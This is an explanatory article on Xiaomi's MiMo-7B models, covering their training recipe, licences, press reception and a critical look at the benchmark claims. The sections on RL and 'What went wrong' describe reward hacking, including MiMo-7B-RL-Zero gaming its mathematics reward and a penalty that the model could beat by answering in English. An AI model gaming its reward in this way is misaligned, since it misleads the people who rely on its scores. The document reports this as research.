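# Xiaomi's MiMo-7B: the April 2025 release and its reported benchmark performance

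## What Xiaomi released on 30 April 2025

On 30 April 2025, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi published MiMo-7B, a family of four language models built for mathematics and programming. Each has about 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Xiaomi reported that the strongest, MiMo-7B-RL, beat OpenAI's closed model o1-mini on benchmarks in both subjects, and also beat QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba model more than four times its size. These results were surprising for a model this small, which takes up roughly 15 gigabytes at the usual precision and fits on one good graphics card. The technical report, LLM-Core Xiaomi's *MiMo* (2025), notes that most successful work of this kind had started from much larger models, of around 32 billion parameters.

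Xiaomi earns most of its revenue from hardware. In the first quarter of 2025 it shipped 41.8 million smartphones, the third-highest number of any maker, according to its *Results Announcement for the Three Months Ended March 31, 2025* (2025). Of the quarter's 111.3 billion yuan in revenue, 50.6 billion came from phones, 32.3 billion from appliances and other connected devices, and 18.1 billion from electric cars, a business then about a year old. The financial news site Investing.com noted in *Xiaomi joins AI race with DeepSeek-like debut model MiMo; Shares surge* (2025) that the AI features on Xiaomi's phones ran largely on Google's Gemini.

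The developers call themselves LLM-Core Xiaomi, where LLM stands for large language model. Deccan Chronicle's *Xiaomi Unveils Its Open-Source AI Model 'MiMo'*, a reprint of Bloomberg's launch story, quotes a post on the messaging app WeChat in which Xiaomi called MiMo "the first taste of our newly established core AI model team". Evidence from the time suggests that MiMo was not the work of Luo Fuli, a researcher who had made her name at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, although some later accounts credit her with it. The technical report lists 21 core contributors and 42 others, and Luo is not among them, though the developers also thank people they do not name. TechNave's *Meet Xiaomi's first AI large language model, MiMo* repeated a report that Xiaomi had tried to recruit her and that she had declined. News of her joining the company dates from November 2025.

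### How such models are made and tested

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, about 25 trillion tokens for MiMo-7B. The resulting base model can continue a text fluently but has not yet been trained to hold a conversation or carry out a task.

Developers then train the base model further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to reproduce example answers. People can write these, but for mathematics and code they often come from another, usually stronger, model. Training on such outputs is called distillation. Xiaomi did some distillation too, using fine-tuning examples that included what its developers call "proprietary distilled data".

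Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answers. The model writes its own answer to a problem, a program scores it, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each complete answer is called a rollout, and the model usually produces several per problem so that the algorithm can compare them. RL suits mathematics and programming because a program can check answers with little computation, by comparing a number or running tests. One weakness is reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, if a programming problem has too few tests, a model can earn full marks by writing the expected outputs directly into its code.

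A reasoning model learns through this kind of training to write out its working at length before giving a final answer. The working can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so developers set a generation length limit, which is the maximum number of tokens the model may write in one response. Xiaomi set this limit at 32,768 tokens for its mathematics and code tests. A response cut off before the model reaches its final answer normally counts as wrong.

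Xiaomi based its launch claim on two benchmarks. AIME is a US school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and a program can mark it because each answer is a whole number. LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming-contest problems sorted by date, so testers can avoid contamination by choosing problems newer than a model's training data. Contamination means that the training data contains benchmark problems or their answers, in which case the model may reproduce a solution it was trained on. The usual score on both benchmarks is pass@1, the share of problems the model solves in a single attempt. With 30 problems, one lucky answer raises an AIME score by more than three percentage points, so Xiaomi ran each year's AIME 32 times and averaged the results.

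### The four checkpoints

Xiaomi published four checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters saved at some stage of its training. One is MiMo-7B-Base, and the other three derive from it.

| Checkpoint | Starting point | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-Base | none (trained from scratch) | pre-training only |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | RL |
| MiMo-7B-SFT | MiMo-7B-Base | SFT |
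| MiMo-7B-RL | MiMo-7B-SFT | RL |

Xiaomi trained MiMo-7B-RL-Zero by applying RL directly to the base model, without first fine-tuning it on example answers. The "Zero" follows DeepSeek's name for a model of the same type, R1-Zero. For MiMo-7B-RL, Xiaomi fine-tuned the base model before applying RL, and this model scored higher on all the mathematics and code benchmarks that Xiaomi ran on the family. Scores for "MiMo" in press reports are nearly always those of MiMo-7B-RL.

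Companies often publish only the finished model. Intermediate checkpoints let outside researchers measure what each stage of training added, or start their own RL from the same base. In launch coverage, SiliconANGLE's *China AI rising* (2025) described the base model and all three models derived from it, while The Decoder's *Xiaomi introduces MiMo-7B, a compact model for math and coding tasks* left out the SFT checkpoint.

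### What was open, and under which licence

Anyone could download the weights (the trained parameters) from Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models, or from ModelScope, its Chinese counterpart. Xiaomi also opened a code repository on GitHub. Ecosyste.ms' *MiMo*, an entry in an index of open-source software, dates the repository to 26 April, four days before the launch, and lists 1,284 stars (users' bookmarks) as of 13 May.

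The repository mainly helped people run the models. Xiaomi recommended its own modified copy of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, because it supported a MiMo feature that speeds up text generation. SGLang, a rival program, could run MiMo within 24 hours of the release. Xiaomi warned in *MiMo-7B-RL*, the model card published with the weights, that it had not verified the models with any other software.

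The technical report covers the training in fair detail, including the rough make-up of the pre-training text, the learning rates, and the RL recipe with some of its engineering. Xiaomi did not release the data. The developers describe a corpus of web pages, academic papers, books, code and synthetic text, and a set of 130,000 mathematics and programming problems for RL, partly from proprietary collections, but they list only the four checkpoints as open-source. MiMo-7B is therefore an open-weights release, though Xiaomi and most of the press called it open source. People outside the company can run the models and train them further, but they cannot repeat the original training. They also cannot search the training data for benchmark problems, so they depend on Xiaomi's account of its own filtering to judge whether the data was contaminated.

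Xiaomi released the model weights under the MIT License and the accompanying code under Apache 2.0. The card for Xiaomi's *MiMo-7B-RL-Zero* reads "This model repository is licensed under the MIT License", and the metadata that Xiaomi (2025) attached to MiMo-7B-RL also lists MIT. The introduction to the GitHub repository, Xiaomi's *MiMo*, reads "This code repository is licensed under the Apache 2.0 License". The use of two licences explains why Product Hunt's *MiMo*, a listing on a site where developers announce new products, gives the licence as Apache 2.0 while the model cards give MIT. For most users the difference matters little, since both licences allow commercial use and modification, though Apache 2.0 also explicitly grants patent rights.

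### "Matching" or "surpassing" o1-mini

Xiaomi announced on 30 April that MiMo "surpassed" both o1-mini and QwQ-32B-Preview on AIME 2024 and 2025 and on version 5 of LiveCodeBench, according to the English version run by the metals-market news service SMM, *Xiaomi Opensources Reasoning Large Model MiMo, Outperforming OpenAI's o1-mini with 7B Parameters* (2025). In the model cards, Xiaomi credits MiMo-7B-RL only with "matching the performance of OpenAI o1-mini" in mathematics and code. The introduction to the technical report has almost the same sentence, with "surpassing" in place of "matching".

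Xiaomi's own measurements put MiMo-7B-RL 2.5 to 5.8 points ahead of o1-mini in mathematics and code. In the abstract of the *MiMo* report, Xiaomi also claims an advantage on "general reasoning tasks", but o1-mini scored higher on all five general benchmarks in the company's own results.

DeepSeek partly influenced the choice of o1-mini as the model to beat. On 20 January 2025, it released R1, a reasoning model with open weights under the MIT licence, and six smaller models distilled from it. DeepSeek (2025) described the two largest distilled models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, as on par with o1-mini. A little over three months later, Xiaomi claimed that its model matched or slightly outperformed o1-mini with 7 billion parameters.

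Its other comparison, with QwQ-32B-Preview, was already out of date. The preview dated from November 2024, and Alibaba had since replaced it with a finished QwQ-32B. *Smartphone giant Xiaomi unveils AI model, joining fierce competition in China*, a South China Morning Post report carried by The Star, correctly names the preview in its text, but a photo caption says MiMo rivals "QwQ-32B". On 29 April, one day before MiMo's release, Alibaba (2025) launched Qwen3, a family of eight open-weights models from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. Xiaomi's comparison tables do not include it. The Decoder's launch coverage put some Qwen3 scores next to MiMo's, and MiMo compared less favourably with them than with the models Xiaomi had chosen.

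### Press, shares and the first-quarter results

Reporters mostly treated the benchmark figures as Xiaomi's claim. Bloomberg was the most explicit, saying it had not independently verified them. Its story focused more on the company's ambitions. Xiaomi said it now intended to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with human-level intellect. It conceded in its WeChat post that 2025 might seem late to start. "We believe AGI is a long-term endeavor," the company wrote.

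Xiaomi's shares rose in Hong Kong that day. Investing.com reported a gain of nearly 5%, to HK$50.0, during trading, and Bloomberg reported more than 5%. It is hard to say how much of the rise was due to MiMo. The Bloomberg story, carried by Deccan Chronicle, noted that other Chinese AI stocks also climbed that day, after state media gave broad coverage to President Xi Jinping's visit to a centre for AI start-ups. Xiaomi's stock was also recovering after losing about 15% since a fatal accident in March involving one of its electric cars.

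On 27 May, Xiaomi mentioned MiMo in its first-quarter results, in a short passage after several sentences on its new phone and watch chips. It described MiMo to investors as "our first open-sourced large language reasoning model". This is narrower than the "first large language model" of some press reports and allows for earlier models. Xiaomi dropped the launch announcement's comparison with OpenAI. Instead, it claimed "outstanding results among large language models with 7 billion parameter size", citing AIME 2024 and 2025 and LiveCodeBench v5. This claim compares MiMo with models of its own size and is much easier to defend than the one in the launch announcement.

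In the same results, Xiaomi renamed its "smart EV and other new initiatives" segment "smart EV, AI and other new initiatives", saying it had "further increased" its investments in AI. The new name reflected Xiaomi's spending on AI more than its income from it. Cars accounted for all but about half a billion of the segment's 18.6 billion yuan in revenue. Xiaomi attributed the rest to "other related businesses" and gave no figure for AI.

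## How the April models were trained

Xiaomi's developers believed that RL can only bring out abilities a model has already gained in pre-training. The *MiMo* report states that the effectiveness of RL "relies on the inherent reasoning potential of the base model". Xiaomi trained its own base model and chose the text with mathematics and programming in mind from the beginning, whereas many groups at the time ran RL on another company's general-purpose base model.

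Research from the same month supported this view. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. They found that the base models could already produce all the lines of reasoning seen in the RL-trained models. RL made the successful ones more frequent, which raises the score on a single attempt. On some problems, the base model found a correct solution within its k attempts and the RL-trained model did not. Xiaomi used the same measure and reported that MiMo-7B-Base beat a 32-billion-parameter base model at every value of k it tested.

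Xiaomi published no comparison with a base model trained on a more ordinary mix of text, so its results cannot show how much the choice of data contributed. A later paper, *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025), reports a comparison of that kind between 8-billion-parameter models, each trained from scratch on a trillion tokens. One was trained only on general text, while worked answers to reasoning problems made up a fifth of the mix for the others. After fine-tuning and RL, the models with early reasoning data led by 19% on difficult benchmarks, and extra fine-tuning of the other model did not close the gap.

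The thesis goes too far if it is taken as a strict limit. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pre-trained very small models on artificial arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 steps. RL on problems of that length improved single-attempt accuracy but not the share of problems solved within 128 attempts, which fits the thesis. RL on problems of 11 to 14 steps, just beyond what the models could reliably do, raised that share as well. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) described a way to go beyond the base model by adding a teacher model's guidance on the hardest problems, so the new ability comes at least partly from the teacher.

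### Pre-training on about 25 trillion tokens

Much of the useful text on the web is in programming tutorials, mathematics blogs and forums. Xiaomi found that the usual tools for extracting text from web pages often lost the equations and code, so it wrote its own tool to keep them. It also improved its software for reading PDFs of papers and books.

Xiaomi next removed duplicates, which its system could do across all its web data within a day. Developers commonly use simple rules to pick out the better pages, but Xiaomi found that these rules threw out good pages with a lot of mathematics or code. It instead fine-tuned small language models to label each page by subject and rate its quality in several respects. It then used the ratings to adjust how often each kind of text appeared in training.

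Xiaomi trained the base model in three stages, with more specialised text in the later ones. The context length in the table is the number of tokens the model can work with at once, including its own answer.

| Stage | Tokens | Main change in the data | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 17.8 trillion | all sources except synthetic answers to reasoning problems; fewer advertisements, news items and job postings | 8,192 |
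| 2 | 4 trillion | mathematics and code raised to about 70% | 8,192 |
| 3 | 2 trillion | about 10% synthetic answers added | 32,768 |

The token counts come from Xiaomi's learning-rate schedule and add up to 23.8 trillion, slightly less than the approximate total of 25 trillion that Xiaomi reports. The longer context in stage 3 prepared the model for RL, where a single answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long.

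Other reasoning models wrote the synthetic text. Xiaomi gave them scientific and technical passages to analyse, mathematics and programming problems to solve, and some general requests, mostly for creative writing. In preliminary experiments, Xiaomi found that, unlike its other data, this text could be repeated in training a very large number of times without the model overfitting, meaning memorising the examples instead of learning from them.

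Xiaomi describes MiMo-7B as "trained from scratch", which is true in the sense that the company did not start from anyone else's parameters. But pre-training, like fine-tuning, involved distillation, because it used synthetic text generated by other models. This text made up a tenth of stage 3, or about 200 billion tokens, more than ten times what the whole SFT set could have contained. Some of the "reasoning potential" that Xiaomi credits to pre-training therefore came from these models, which it calls "advanced reasoning models" without giving their names or sizes.

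### Predicting more than one token at a time

Reasoning models are slow because they generate so many tokens, and an ordinary language model has to run in full for each one. Xiaomi sped up generation with multi-token prediction (MTP), an idea it took from DeepSeek's V3 model. During pre-training, a small extra layer learned to predict a token further ahead while the main model learned to predict the next one.

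After training, the extra layer is useful for speculative decoding, a method of generating text faster. The layer predicts a token ahead of the main model, using little computation. The main model then checks that prediction and computes the following token in the same run. If the prediction is acceptable, one run yields two tokens; otherwise, the main model substitutes its own token and little time is lost. Because the main model checks every prediction, the speedup doesn't make the answers worse.

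On AIME 2024 problems, the main model accepted about 90% of the guesses, so it produced an average of roughly 1.9 tokens per run. The acceptance rate is so high because the wording of long mathematical reasoning is often predictable. The actual speedup is smaller than 1.9 times because guessing and checking also take time.

After pre-training, Xiaomi also made two copies of the multiple-token prediction (MTP) layer and trained them to predict tokens further ahead. Even the third layer's predictions had an acceptance rate above 75%. According to Xiaomi's model card, the MTP layers were trained further during supervised fine-tuning but frozen during reinforcement learning. Xiaomi says MTP also improved the model itself, but it published no scores for a version trained without MTP.

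### Fine-tuning and the choice of RL problems

For the April models, Xiaomi fine-tuned the base model on about 500,000 examples from open datasets and its own distilled data. It removed answers that were incomplete or mixed languages, kept at most eight answers per question, and removed questions that overlapped with the benchmarks.

The RL problems included 100,000 in mathematics and 30,000 in programming. Xiaomi removed two kinds of mathematics problems: proofs, which have no single answer to compare, and multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing. It left the remaining questions unchanged, whereas *DAPO* (2025), an RL recipe from the Chinese technology company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used a language model to rewrite questions so that every answer was a whole number. Whole numbers are easier to mark, but Xiaomi considered the original questions less prone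 to reward hacking.

Xiaomi then filtered the problems by difficulty. It dropped mathematics problems that advanced reasoning models could not solve, because these were either too hard or came with a wrong answer. A fine-tuned version of MiMo-7B tried each remaining problem 16 times, and Xiaomi dropped those the model answered correctly at least 15 times, a success rate above 90%. This step removed about half of the problems.

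Programming problems went through similar checks. Xiaomi removed problems that had no test cases and those whose reference solution failed any test. It kept a problem without a reference solution only if advanced reasoning models had passed at least one test in 16 attempts. It then removed the problems that the fine-tuned MiMo-7B solved all 16 times.

### How the model learned from its own answers

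Xiaomi used a modified version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL algorithm from DeepSeek. For each problem the model writes a group of rollouts, and each receives a reward, r. The algorithm then compares every rollout with the rest of its group by calculating its advantage:

A = (r − mean) / std

Here "mean" is the average reward in the group and "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of the rewards' spread. If the model answers a mathematics problem four times and only the first answer is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. A correct answer has a larger advantage when it is rare.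 If three of the four answers had been right, each correct answer would have had an advantage of only about 0.58.

If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the problem, even though generating the answers took as much computation as usual.

Xiaomi's first remedy was dynamic sampling, which it took from *DAPO*. The system generates answers to more problems than it needs, discards the problems whose answers are all right or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full. *DAPO* reports that adding dynamic sampling, the last of its techniques, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50. Dynamic sampling also keeps training focused on problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, and Zhang and colleagues later found that RL can add new ability on such problems.

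As MiMo improved, however, it solved more of the problems on every attempt, and the system had to discard more answers to fill each batch. Deleting these problems would have saved time, but Xiaomi found that this made training unstable, so it moved them into a separate pool and drew from that pool with a probability of 10% whenever it needed a problem. Xiaomi reports that this kept training stable and wasted fewer rollouts, especially late in the run.

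Two other changes let the model move further from its starting point. Xiaomi removed a penalty that GRPO normally applies when a model drifts too far from an earlier version of itself. It also loosened the limit on how much more likely a token can become in one update. The usual limit is 20%, so a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, which makes it hard for a rare but useful step to become common.

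### Partial credit for programs

For mathematics, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. Programming problems can have hundreds of tests, and earlier projects such as DeepSeek's R1 gave a reward only if the program passed all of them. On a hard problem, a model may never pass them all, so every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Xiaomi's solution was to base the reward on the difficulty of the tests, modelled on the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants earn points for solving parts of a problem. Xiaomi had several models attempt each problem many times, then grouped the tests by how often the resulting programs passed them. It treated the tests with the lowest pass rates as the hardest.

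Xiaomi tried two ways of awarding points to programs. In the strict scheme, a program earns the points for a group of tests only if it passes every test in that group and in all easier groups. The soft scheme divides each group's points equally among its tests and awards a test's share if the program passes it. The table shows how both schemes would score one program, using illustrative numbers of tests and points.

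| Group | Tests | Points | Tests passed | Strict reward | Soft reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 3 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Hard | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | about 0.17 |
| **Total** | 10 | 1.0 | 7 | **0.2** | **about 0.57** |

Under all-or-nothing scoring, this program would earn 0, the same as one that does not run. With partial credit, better failures score higher than worse ones, so programs in a group can have different advantages even if none is correct. The soft scheme makes finer distinctions, but it may also reward a bad program that passes a few tests by luck, which is less likely under the strict scheme. Xiaomi compared both with all-or-nothing scoring but does not say which one it used for the released models.

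### Keeping the processors busy

Simple dynamic sampling is slow because most processors finish early and then wait for the few still generating very long answers. In Xiaomi's test on 256 Nvidia H20 chips, the chips were idle 69% of the time. Xiaomi's "Seamless Rollout Engine" starts new answers as soon as a processor is free and grades finished ones while others are being generated. When the batch is full, it lets the answers that began earlier finish before stopping the rest, since stopping immediately would tend to cut off long answers. Training ran 2.29 times as fast as with simple dynamic sampling, and idle time fell to 28%, though Xiaomi measured this over only five training steps. Training without dynamic sampling was slightly faster, at 2.45 times, but spent part of each batch on problems from which the model learned nothing.

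### What went wrong

In its first RL steps, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero mainly learned to put its answer where the marking program checks for it. Xiaomi tried to teach this in advance with a small amount of fine-tuning. The resulting model started out ahead of MiMo-7B-RL-Zero but fell behind after about 500 steps and ended with a lower score. MiMo-7B-RL, which had much more fine-tuning, did better than both.

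All three models had the same base, and the differences between them came from the fine-tuning. This complicates the thesis that the base model decides how far RL can go. Even without RL, MiMo-7B-SFT scored about as well as MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, so the distilled examples seem to have taught the model more than how to format its answers.

Late in its training, between steps 2,000 and 2,500, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero continued to improve at programming, while its results in mathematics fluctuated and declined. After looking at its answers, the developers concluded that it had begun to hack the reward for mathematics problems. They say this was much harder in programming, where an answer has to pass many tests. MiMo-7B-RL improved steadily in both subjects. The developers give no examples of the hacking, so it is difficult to judge whether it explains the whole decline.

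Xiaomi had tried to prevent this by using only rule-based rewards for accuracy, in its words "to avoid potential reward hacking". DeepSeek had argued more fully for the same choice in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It had found that when a second neural network is trained to judge the answers, models learn to exploit the judge's mistakes if RL runs for long enough. A fixed rule removes that risk, but a rule that compares only final answers still gives full marks for a lucky guess or for faulty working that ends in the right number. Xiaomi concluded that RL needs better mathematics problems. Marking the working may also help. Zhang and colleagues found that it reduced reward hacking in their small models, but they had a complete correct solution to compare with each answer, which most collections of mathematics problems lack.

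During RL from the base model, MiMo's answers began to switch between Chinese and English, as had happened with DeepSeek's R1-Zero. In training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language and accepted slightly lower performance. Xiaomi tried a penalty for mixing languages. A program can easily find Chinese characters in an English answer, but English words in a Chinese answer may be a legitimate part of a formula or code. The penalty did not fully solve the problem, and the model could now earn a high score by answering every question in English, even those asked in Chinese. Xiaomi's description of its final rewards includes no such penalty.

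## What the April benchmark scores show

Xiaomi tested MiMo-7B-RL at a temperature of 0.6. Temperature controls how readily a model picks a token other than the most likely one, and at 0.6 the model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. To reduce the effect of this variation, Xiaomi averaged 32 runs for each year's AIME and 8 for LiveCodeBench. MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, had only one run, according to Xiaomi's model card. Answers were limited to 32,768 tokens on the mathematics, code and science tests and 8,192 on the others.

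The table compares MiMo-7B-RL with three other reasoning models, using Xiaomi's results. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. All scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Content | MiMo-7B-RL | o1-mini | QwQ-32B-Preview | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | mathematics | 95.8 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 93.9 |
| AIME 2024 | mathematics | 68.2 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 69.7 |
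| AIME 2025 | mathematics | 55.4 | 50.7 | 32.4 | 48.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | programming, August 2024 to January 2025 | 57.8 | 53.8 | 41.9 | 53.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | programming, from February 2025 | 49.3 | 46.8 | 39.1 | 31.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 54.4 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 59.1 |
| SuperGPQA | graduate-level questions in 285 disciplines | 40.5 | 45.2 | 43.6 | 40.6 |
| DROP | reading comprehension | 78.7 | 83.9 | 71.2 | 85.5 |
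| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 58.6 | 80.3 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| IFEval | following exact instructions | 61.0 | 84.8 | 40.4 | 78.3 |

MiMo-7B-RL scored higher than o1-mini on all five mathematics and code tests and lower on all five general ones. Its biggest lead was 5.8 points, on MATH500, while it trailed by 21.7 points on MMLU-Pro and 23.8 on IFEval. This split is unsurprising, since Xiaomi's RL problems covered only mathematics and programming. But o1-mini was also a specialist, and OpenAI (2024) warned at launch that the model's knowledge of dates, biographies and trivia was comparable to that of small language models.

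The 14-billion-parameter model led MiMo on AIME 2024 and on all five general tests, though by only 0.1 points on SuperGPQA. In the *MiMo* report, Xiaomi says MiMo's general performance exceeds that of QwQ-32B-Preview; MiMo scored higher on three of the five general tests. MiMo's clearest win was over R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of its own size, which it beat on all ten benchmarks, including by 12.7 and 16.6 points on the two AIMEs and 20.2 on LiveCodeBench v5.

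### Which scores Xiaomi measured itself

Xiaomi's table doesn't show who measured each score. Seven of o1-mini's ten scores also appear in the *DeepSeek-R1* report, and all seven match to the decimal. The four scores that both reports give for QwQ-32B-Preview also match, as do the four for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Xiaomi almost certainly copied these scores. It probably produced the AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench v6 and SuperGPQA results itself, along with a few general scores for the open models.

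Copying published scores is common, and it did little harm to the comparisons in mathematics and code, because DeepSeek had used the same temperature and 32,768-token limit as Xiaomi. It may have put MiMo at a disadvantage on three of the general tests, MMLU-Pro, DROP and IFEval, where Xiaomi gave MiMo only 8,192 tokens and DeepSeek still allowed 32,768. A reasoning model can reach the lower limit before it finishes its answer. Xiaomi does not say how often this happened, but gaps of more than 20 points are probably too large for it to be the main cause.

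Other groups reported different scores for o1-mini. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) lists it at 54.8 on AIME 2025, while Xiaomi lists it at 50.7. Microsoft's figure would reduce MiMo's lead from 4.7 points to 0.6. OpenAI's launch post gave o1-mini 70.0% on AIME without naming the year. The post appeared in September 2024, before the 2025 competition, so the natural comparison is with MiMo's slightly lower 68.2 on AIME 2024.

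Xiaomi's LiveCodeBench v6 scores for the DeepSeek models look wrong. Between v5 and v6, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B falls by 21.2 points in Xiaomi's table and the 7-billion-parameter version by 13.7, while no other model falls by more than 8.5. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, covers the same range of dates and lists the two models at 47.9 and 34.1, while Xiaomi lists them at 31.9 and 23.9. If NVIDIA's figures are right, MiMo leads the 14-billion-parameter model on v6 by 1.4 points rather than 17.4. Xiaomi may have run the DeepSeek models with an unsuitable prompt or setting, but its report does not give enough detail to tell.

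### What 4.7 points on AIME amounts to

A 4.7-point lead on AIME, which has 30 problems, equals about 1.4 problems (0.047 × 30 = 1.41). Whether that lead is meaningful depends on how much chance affects the scores.

Some of the chance variation in these scores comes from the model's own randomness. For the models that Microsoft tested itself, the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* gives standard deviations of 1.8 to 6.5 points on AIME, so one run can easily differ from the next by more than MiMo's lead. Xiaomi averaged 32 runs, which divides this noise by the square root of 32, or about 5.7, and leaves roughly one point or less.

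They could not do anything about the small number of problems. A different set of 30, equally hard on average, might have suited MiMo better or worse, and running the same 30 again adds no new ones. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. It is largest for a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.091, or about 9 points

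The error is smaller if the model solves many of the problems only some of the time. The error in the difference between two models is also usually smaller than their separate errors would suggest, because both face the same problems and a hard set lowers both scores. Calculating it requires each model's success rate on each problem, which Xiaomi did not publish. A lead of 4.7 points would be at least twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, only if the gap between the models had a standard deviation of about 13 points or less across problems. The gap between two separately trained models would probably vary more than that, since one can often solve a problem that the other cannot.

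AIME 2025 alone cannot establish that MiMo was better than o1-mini at mathematics. Adding AIME 2024, where MiMo led by 4.6 points, brings its combined lead to less than three problems out of 60. The MATH500 result is statistically stronger, because MiMo's 5.8-point lead there amounts to 29 problems and the standard error of the difference is below two points. However, MATH500 comes from a collection that has been public since 2021, which makes contamination more likely. All five comparisons favor MiMo, which also supports Xiaomi's case, though two of them depend on the accuracy of Xiaomi's own measurements of o1-mini.

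### The choice of rivals

Like QwQ-32B-Preview, o1-mini was out of date when Xiaomi published MiMo. It was more than seven months old, and OpenAI (2025) had released a newer small reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January. Qwen3 was so new that Xiaomi had little chance to include it.

The next table shows how MiMo compares with models that Xiaomi left out. The scores come from *DeepSeek-R1*, *AceReason-Nemotron*, the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* and The Decoder. Different groups ran the tests, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

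| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MiMo-7B-RL** | 68.2 | 55.4 | 57.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 54.9 | 57.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5 | 65.8 | 63.4 |
| o3-mini (high setting) | 88.0 | 82.5 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | – | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | – | – | 62.6 |

The finished QwQ-32B scored more than 10 points above MiMo on both AIMEs, whereas the preview had been 18 to 23 points behind. If Xiaomi's table had included the finished version, the company could not have claimed to beat Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. MiMo also looks less exceptional for its size when compared with Qwen3. Qwen3-4B, with a little over half as many parameters, came within 3.6 points of MiMo on LiveCodeBench v5. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 4.8 points higher than MiMo, and it is a larger model but uses only about 3 billion of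 its parameters for each token.

Xiaomi also left out some comparisons that would have reflected well on MiMo. The model roughly matched DeepSeek's distilled models with 32 and 70 billion parameters on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench v5, and was slightly behind them on AIME 2024. Keeping up with a model ten times its size is arguably more impressive than beating an outdated preview.

Developers noticed the selection of models at launch. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, thm's thread *Xiaomi MiMo Reasoning Model* drew 482 points and 172 comments within about a week. One commenter found it funny that the benchmarks left out the top models, such as OpenAI's o3. Another replied that those were proprietary and much larger. That is a fair reason to leave out o3, but not QwQ-32B, which had open weights and was the same size as the preview Xiaomi included.

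### The base model against 32-billion-parameter models

Xiaomi also claims that MiMo-7B-Base has more reasoning potential than "much larger 32B models". It bases this claim on pass@k curves and the results of applying RL, rather than on ordinary benchmark scores, since its table for the base model includes only rivals with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Pass@k curves count the problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. On these curves, MiMo-7B-Base's lead over the only 32-billion-parameter model in the comparison grew with k, most clearly on LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench curve makes the result more convincing because, with enough attempts, a model may hit the right whole number on an AIME problem by luck, but it is unlikely to write a program that passes a full set of tests by luck.

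The RL results also suggest that MiMo's base model is strong. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero scored 56.4 on AIME 2024 and 49.1 on LiveCodeBench v5. DeepSeek had also applied RL directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, for more than 10,000 steps, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores of 47.0 and 40.2. A model of that size trained with ByteDance's DAPO recipe scored 50 on AIME 2024. These projects used different problems and different versions of the algorithm, so some of MiMo's advantage may come from Xiaomi's RL rather than its base model. Xiaomi also plotted its own RL run from Qwen2.5-32B, and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero outperformed it. This is a closer comparison, although the report does not say whether the two runs were otherwise identical.

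Together, the results are good evidence that MiMo-7B-Base was a better starting point for RL on contest problems than Qwen2.5-32B. They do not show that it was the better base model in general, or that it would beat other 32B models.

The comparison with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B is odd. MiMo-7B-Base scored much higher on AIME 2024 (32.9 to 10.1) and LiveCodeBench v5 (32.9 to 5.0). But it scored lower on easier mathematics, both on the primary-school word problems of GSM8K (75.2 to 80.2) and on MATH (37.4 to 44.3). It also trailed on HumanEval and MBPP, which consist of short programming exercises. A model that solves a third of AIME problems should do much better than 37.4 on MATH, and after RL alone MiMo scored 93.6 on MATH500.

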